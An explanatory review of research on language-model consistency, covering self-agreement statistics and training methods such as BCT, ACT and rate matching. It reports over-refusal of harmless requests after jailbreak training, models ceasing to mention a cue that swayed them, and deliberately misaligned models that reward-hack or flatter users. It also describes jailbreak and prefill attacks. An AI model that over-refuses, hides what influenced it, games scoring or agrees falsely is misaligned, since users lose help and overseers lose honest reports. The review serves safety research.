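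Results from the same model tend to be alike, so the 440 pairs are not independent observations. Allowing for this raised the p-value from below 0.000001 to 0.036, with a 95% confidence interval for β₂ of about 0.07 to 2.16. The association came almost entirely from differences between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (β₂ = 0.147, p = 0.66).

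The result effectively rests on about nine data points. The medical analysis leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because its API closed during the project. One appendix still gives the number of models as ten, but 440 pairs fit nine models and 49 concepts. Four of the nine are OpenAI models. With so few models, any other trait that differs between them, such as a tendency to say yes, could produce the association.

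The result also depends on which tests count towards consistency. Leaving out one test at a time raised the p-value above 0.05 in four of 12 cases. Without the test of incomplete reasoning, β₂ fell to 0.617 and the p-value rose to 0.236. It is odd that this test matters so much, because a model scores high on it by noticing that an explanation leaves something out, which ought to help the model avoid omissions like the one about chest tightness.

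The study is therefore weak evidence that more consistent models make more mistakes, and it can't show that one causes the other. It is better evidence against assuming that, if two models have similar exam scores, the more consistent one would be safer for a hospital to use.

### Why one model's answers are not independent evidence

Majority voting, semantic entropy and self-checking all compare outputs from the same weights. Each sample involves new random choices, and self-checking uses a different question, but anything the model has learned wrongly can affect all the outputs. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of which answers the model tends to give, but it can't show whether those answers are true.

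Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It then answers each question again, or checks its answer, and is again right on 80. How much their agreement is worth depends on how many errors the two rounds share:

| Errors in the two rounds | Questions on which they agree | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68 | 94% |
| 14 of 20 shared | 88 | 84% |
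| All shared | 100 | 80% |

When the two rounds make all the same errors, an answer they agree on is 80% likely to be right, the same as an answer from the first round alone. The rounds also agree most often in this case, so a high rate of agreement can be a sign that agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

Changing the wording doesn't make the errors independent either. When Faghih and colleagues took the most frequent verdict across paraphrases, GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA rose only from 38.3% to 38.4%.

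A different model is a better check. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the ranking score for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors from 79% to 87%. However, Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes.

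### When agreement is still informative

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. Two unrelated errors on an open-ended mathematics problem will seldom give the same number, whereas two random errors on a four-option question will match a third of the time. In Althoubi's experiment, ranking Qwen3's answers by agreement placed right answers above wrong ones 92–96% of the time on MATH-500, and 81–89% of the time on the other four benchmarks. The scores were slightly lower with reasoning than without it, but still well above chance.

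On multiple-choice questions, a model may also choose an option because of its position. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%. Testers can guard against this by changing the order between samples, so that a model that tends to choose option B gives conflicting answers. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi advises caution about this figure because it comes from students' separate experiments, which did not record the exact version of the model.

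Developers can measure how often agreeing answers are right by using questions with known answers. If 95% of unanimous answers are right, that is a reasonable estimate for similar questions put to the same model, but it may not hold for another model. Althoubi combined agreement with five other signals to estimate the chance that an answer was right. When fitted to Olmo 3, an open-weight model family, these estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. When fitted to Gemma 3 and applied to Olmo 3, they differed by 34 points.

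## Can a model be trained to be consistent, and what else changes?

Consistency training tries to extend a model's good behaviour on one version of a prompt to other versions. For example, a model may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, or refuse a harmful request until someone presents it as part of a story. The training uses the model's own outputs or activations as the target, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each prompt, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes.

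### Adding a penalty for disagreement

Pres and colleagues want developers to keep the ordinary training objective, L, and add the consistency score φ, which is 0 when the answers to related inputs fit together and −1 when they don't. Training then looks for the weights θ that maximise

L(θ) + λ E[φ]

where E[φ] is the average of φ over sampled answers and λ sets how much consistency counts. Since φ is never positive, the second term acts as a penalty.

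Training has to keep the ordinary objective because a model can easily avoid the consistency penalty without being useful. Suppose L is the share of correct answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and contradicts itself on 20% of related pairs scores 0.8 − 0.2λ. A model that answers "I'm not sure" to everything is never right but never contradicts itself, so it scores 0. With λ = 1, the first model scores higher, at 0.6. If training used only the penalty, the first model would score −0.2 and the second would still score 0, so the second would be preferred. The second would also score higher with both terms if λ were greater than 4.

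Pres and colleagues suggest two safeguards. Developers can train for consistency while also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or they can train for consistency last and penalise the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

One objection to this approach is that someone still has to decide which inputs are related and how their answers should fit together. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. Their reply is convincing for paraphrases but less so for logical relations, where their own rule wrongly penalises a model for rejecting two false statements that contradict each other.

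They concede that consistency training might make models too rigid for tasks where the context should affect the answer, and that nobody yet knows when this happens. They argue that a model that could consistently explain its own behaviour might be worth some loss of accuracy where mistakes have serious consequences. This argument supports training a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour, but is little help in deciding whether to train for other kinds of consistency.

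Another objection is that researchers have often built useful structure into networks by hand, only for larger general-purpose networks to outperform them. Pres and colleagues answer that they would constrain a model's behaviour but not its architecture, so the model could still benefit from scale.

### Training on the answer to a clean prompt

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 to stop irrelevant cues from changing a model's answers. Irpan and colleagues applied it to sycophancy and jailbreaks. For sycophancy, it works as follows:

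1. Start with a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
2. Make a wrapped prompt by putting "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it.
3. Let the model answer the clean prompt before any training, and save its answer, y. It might be "The answer is (B)".
4. Train the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

The loss is

L_BCT = −Σ log p(y_t | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

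where y_t is the answer's token number t. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. If the model gives its saved answer a probability of 0.2 after the wrapped prompt, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). At 0.9, it is 0.11.

The target always comes from the model being trained, so when developers improve a model or change its rules, they can generate new targets instead of relying on answers from an older system.

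### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which acts before the model writes anything. As a model reads a prompt, each layer adds its results to a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. A cue at the start of the prompt changes these numbers for every later token, even when the question is worded the same.

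To test whether removing this difference would help, the researchers first tried activation patching. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, as it read a clean prompt, then copied them over its activations as it read the wrapped version. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, while patching a single layer raised it only to 65%. The remaining failures could be ordinary factual errors, or the model could still have attended to the cue while writing its answer, because patching had stopped by then.

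Patching is impractical as a defence because it needs a clean version of every prompt. ACT instead trains the model to produce similar activations by itself:

L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_t,l(wrapped) − h⁰_t,l(clean)‖²

Here h_t,l is the list of activations at token t and layer l, and h⁰ is the same list in the model before training. The double bars denote the distance between the lists. The clean activations stay fixed, so training changes only how the model processes the wrapped prompt.

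ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which in the arithmetic example is the whole question. Matching every position made training unstable. After training, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, so ACT achieved about 40% of the improvement from patching. BCT reached 62%.

### Sycophancy, jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals

Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model, with reasoning turned off. They trained separate versions for sycophancy (the first two columns below) and jailbreaks (the last three). The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, from two test sets.

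| % | Sycophancy avoided | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Training on an older model's answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

The sycophancy gains are small, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash already avoided sycophancy on most questions. Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve. Its rate of avoiding sycophancy rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, and its MMLU accuracy rose slightly.

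BCT almost eliminated the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The training data help explain this. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguised form, so the right response was always to refuse. A model can do well on such data by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. Developers usually mix in harmless requests to prevent this, but the researchers left them out to compare the methods in isolation. The two sets of harmless requests used for testing are small (86 and 105 prompts) and unrepresentative of what users normally ask.

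Some of the protection seems to come from training on refusals, even those written by another model. Training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous version, reduced successful jailbreaks to 11.2%, and the model still answered more harmless requests than it did after BCT. For sycophancy, the older answers came from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them cut MMLU accuracy by 24 points. Using the model's own answers therefore matters most when the alternative is answers from a much weaker model.

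### Training across paraphrases

No paraphrase of a question is the clean version that the others should match, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) used the model's majority answer as the training target. If a model answers "the Black Sea" to three wordings of a question about the Danube and "the Adriatic" to two, training raises the probability of "the Black Sea" for all five. The method skips questions where no answer has more than half the votes. A second part of the loss takes the wordings where the model was less confident or gave a different answer, and moves its output probabilities on them towards those on the wordings where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

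They tested the method on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 prompt formats each. For Qwen2.5 3B, pairwise agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, rose by 8.9. Nearly all of this came from the majority vote, which alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. An earlier method, which trained the model to match its outputs across pairs of wordings without a vote, slightly reduced agreement.

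The model could improve without being given correct answers because its majority answer across wordings was often better than its answer to any one wording. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, F1 rose from 35 to 70. But where the model was weak, the majority answer was often wrong. On WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

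The improvement often carried over to other tasks. After training on one dataset, the model had higher F1 on a different dataset in 74 of 80 comparisons and higher agreement in 64.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, instead trained models to check their own consistency. Choi instructed the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and confirm that it would choose the same option for both. Choi then measured accuracy on three wordings of each question, with the options in eight orders. The table shows the published consistency scores converted to an average spread, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings in percentage points. A lower spread means more consistent answers.

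| Before → after training | Accuracy, general knowledge (%) | Spread, general knowledge | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | Spread, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

All three models became more consistent and more accurate in general knowledge. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

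Llama's large gains in consistency are probably overstated, because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on those questions. The smaller gains for Mistral and Qwen don't have this problem.

### Training on what a statement implies

Software can repair a contradictory set of answers by choosing which to discard, but this leaves the model unchanged. Deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model itself. It starts with a statement such as "The Danube reaches the sea in Romania". The model writes further statements that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then picks the most probable consistent set of statements and trains the model on it.

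If the starting statement comes from a reliable source, the method can teach a model both the new fact and what follows from it. Training on the new fact alone might leave the model with old answers that conflict with that fact. If the statement comes from the model itself, nobody has to supply any facts. But as with repair, the chosen set may include a confident mistake, and training would then reinforce both the mistake and its implications.

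Li and colleagues used a simpler method to reduce the mismatch between a model's answers and its later evaluations of them. They trained the model only on cases where the two agreed. This, too, can reinforce a wrong answer that the model labels correct.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

A model's answer to a clean prompt never mentions the user's opinion, because the prompt contains none. BCT trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt, which discourages both following the opinion and mentioning it. A model that used to write, "You prefer A, and your argument is reasonable, so I choose A," might leave out the user's preference after training and still choose A. Anyone who reads its reasoning to find out what influenced it would then miss the user's opinion.

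Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found evidence of this and proposed an alternative. Rate matching compares only how often the model chooses the suggested answer with and without the cue, and leaves the rest of the response free. For each response to the wrapped prompt, the reward is

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't, p is the share of responses to the wrapped prompt that choose it, and p_ref is the share without the cue. Suppose these shares are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the suggestion earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the second kind more common. Once the two shares match, the reward is zero for every response.

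The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that included an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on very hard questions with six kinds of cue. BCT reduced switches to the suggested answer more than rate matching did on the kind of cue used in training. On the five new kinds, the two methods worked equally well for Llama, but only rate matching reduced switches on average for GPT-OSS-20B. BCT failed to do so mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

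Imran and colleagues then looked only at responses that had switched to the suggested answer and counted how many mentioned the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned it much less often, even for new kinds of cue. Training on two copies of the clean prompt didn't have this effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the change. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, except that GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the training cue less often.

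Some of the switches happened by chance, because the researchers drew only one response to each prompt. If BCT removed mainly the switches that the cue had caused, a larger share of the rest would be accidental, and the model would mention the cue less often. But both methods reduced Llama's switches on new cues by about the same amount, and only BCT made the mentions much rarer. Chance is therefore unlikely to fully explain the drop in mentions.

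Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching required more computing, because it sampled 128 responses to each of the two versions of a question, for a total of 16,384. It also can't guarantee that a model will keep mentioning cues. If nearly every response that mentions the cue also follows it, a penalty for following the cue will also discourage mentioning it.

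### Where to enforce consistency

Each layer of a language model combines attention with an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried matching either the attention patterns or the MLP activations between clean and wrapped prompts, and compared both methods with ACT and BCT.

The best method depended on the problem. Averaged over five models, matching attention patterns cut one measure of sycophancy to 2% of its original level, and matching MLP activations cut it to 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT.

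BCT was the only method that worked against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". The user's request is identical with and without the attack, and a token's activations don't depend on the tokens after it, so methods that compare activations across the request have almost nothing to correct. BCT trains the reply directly, and after training, prefills no longer increased compliance.

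Training against one problem also affected others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better in every column. Frustration means text that resembles distress after a user repeatedly rejects Gemma's answers. A language model rated it from 0 to 10.

| Training | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Frustration | Extra compliance after a planted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
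| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy, matching MLP activations | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Against jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

The model that learned to respond calmly to rejection complied with far more jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep engaging with the user under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

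Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy but not jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT on the same model, with requests from the same collection, and cut successful attacks from 76% to 11%. The effect of BCT therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data and settings.

The three methods that match activations or attention changed the model's internals in similar ways, and training with one also reduced the losses of the others. BCT changed the internals in a different direction. Neither Gautam and colleagues nor Irpan and colleagues found any benefit from combining the two approaches.

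### Training models that already misbehave

Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts. They warned that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe if it didn't. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models came from seven open-weight systems with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults:

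- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training topic. Some models, for instance, learned to give risky financial advice and then behaved badly on other subjects.
- Spurious correlations are misleading shortcuts, such as rating a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance".
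- Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

Africa and Mani applied seven methods to these models. Two were BCT and ACT. The other five had the model generate responses to new prompts and then trained it on them:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
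- Diverse decoding generates responses in three different ways, and a separate small model chooses one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an answer in three formats and keeps the standard one if it agrees with at least one other.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its response from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

The paper reports 602 runs in total, but the run counts for the four faults add up to 682, apparently because the total includes only 80 of the 160 runs with BCT and ACT. Because effects varied so much, the main measure was how often a fault became less frequent, where 50% would mean no overall tendency.

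| | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods | Average change with BCT (points) | Average change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, while sycophancy usually rose. The reward hacking result depends heavily on BCT and ACT, which reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs. The published counts imply that the other five methods together reduced it in only about 53% of runs. Sycophancy rose more broadly across methods, and with BCT and ACT excluded, it still fell in only about a quarter of runs.

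### Did consistency cause the changes?

Any further training might change a model's faults, so Africa and Mani ran a control called greedy self-training. They had the model write one response to each prompt with greedy decoding, then trained it on those responses with no comparison, scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by an average of 7.1 points. Emergent misalignment fell in 80%, but by only 0.8 points. Much of the apparent benefit of the five response-generating methods may therefore come from training a model on its own outputs, even without a consistency check.

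Sycophancy hardly changed in the control, falling by 0.7 points on average. It rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani conclude that choosing or revising responses causes the increase. The evidence for this is weaker, because they report a significant difference from the control only for multi-view consistency. ACT also raised sycophancy, by 18.8 points, without choosing or revising responses.

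Selecting among a model's responses can, in principle, greatly change how often the output is sycophantic. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are sycophantic and a method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic responses always score higher, the chosen one is sycophantic 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If honest responses always score higher, the figure is 3% (0.3³). If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the figure stays at 30%.

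In most of the cases that Africa and Mani examined, scores had little to do with misbehaviour, the rate of which differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses. For reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, using a single response worked about as well as choosing among as many as 16. They therefore attribute most of the changes to a shift in distribution. The saved responses as a group differ from what the misaligned model would normally write, and training on them moves the model towards their style, even without selecting the better ones.

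They also suggest why the faults respond differently. Reward hacking takes many forms and depends on details of the task, so it may not persist when the prompts or sampling method change. Sycophancy follows one simple pattern of praise and agreement that fits almost any prompt. As evidence, they compared the responses that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced for training, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures how much two models differ, while the explanation is about whether one model's behaviour stays the same when its prompt changes. Testing the same model on many variants of a prompt would be more direct.

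Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether consistency is the cause. They used a separate reward model to choose the training responses, so the model being trained never judged or compared its own outputs. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment again fell, and sycophancy again rose.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained, but the average change was −0.2 points in the versions Meta had also trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses to guide training. The versions also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the later training prevented the increase.

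This fits the results from Irpan and colleagues, whose Gemma and Gemini models had all been through such training. When a model answers the clean prompt honestly, copying that answer to the wrapped prompt reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani started with sycophantic models and report that the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, so copying those answers would spread the problem.

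That explanation doesn't quite fit the example they give. Its clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no opinion for the model to agree with. A model might still praise the user or confirm an answer that nobody gave, but the only way to know how often this happened is to check the saved responses.
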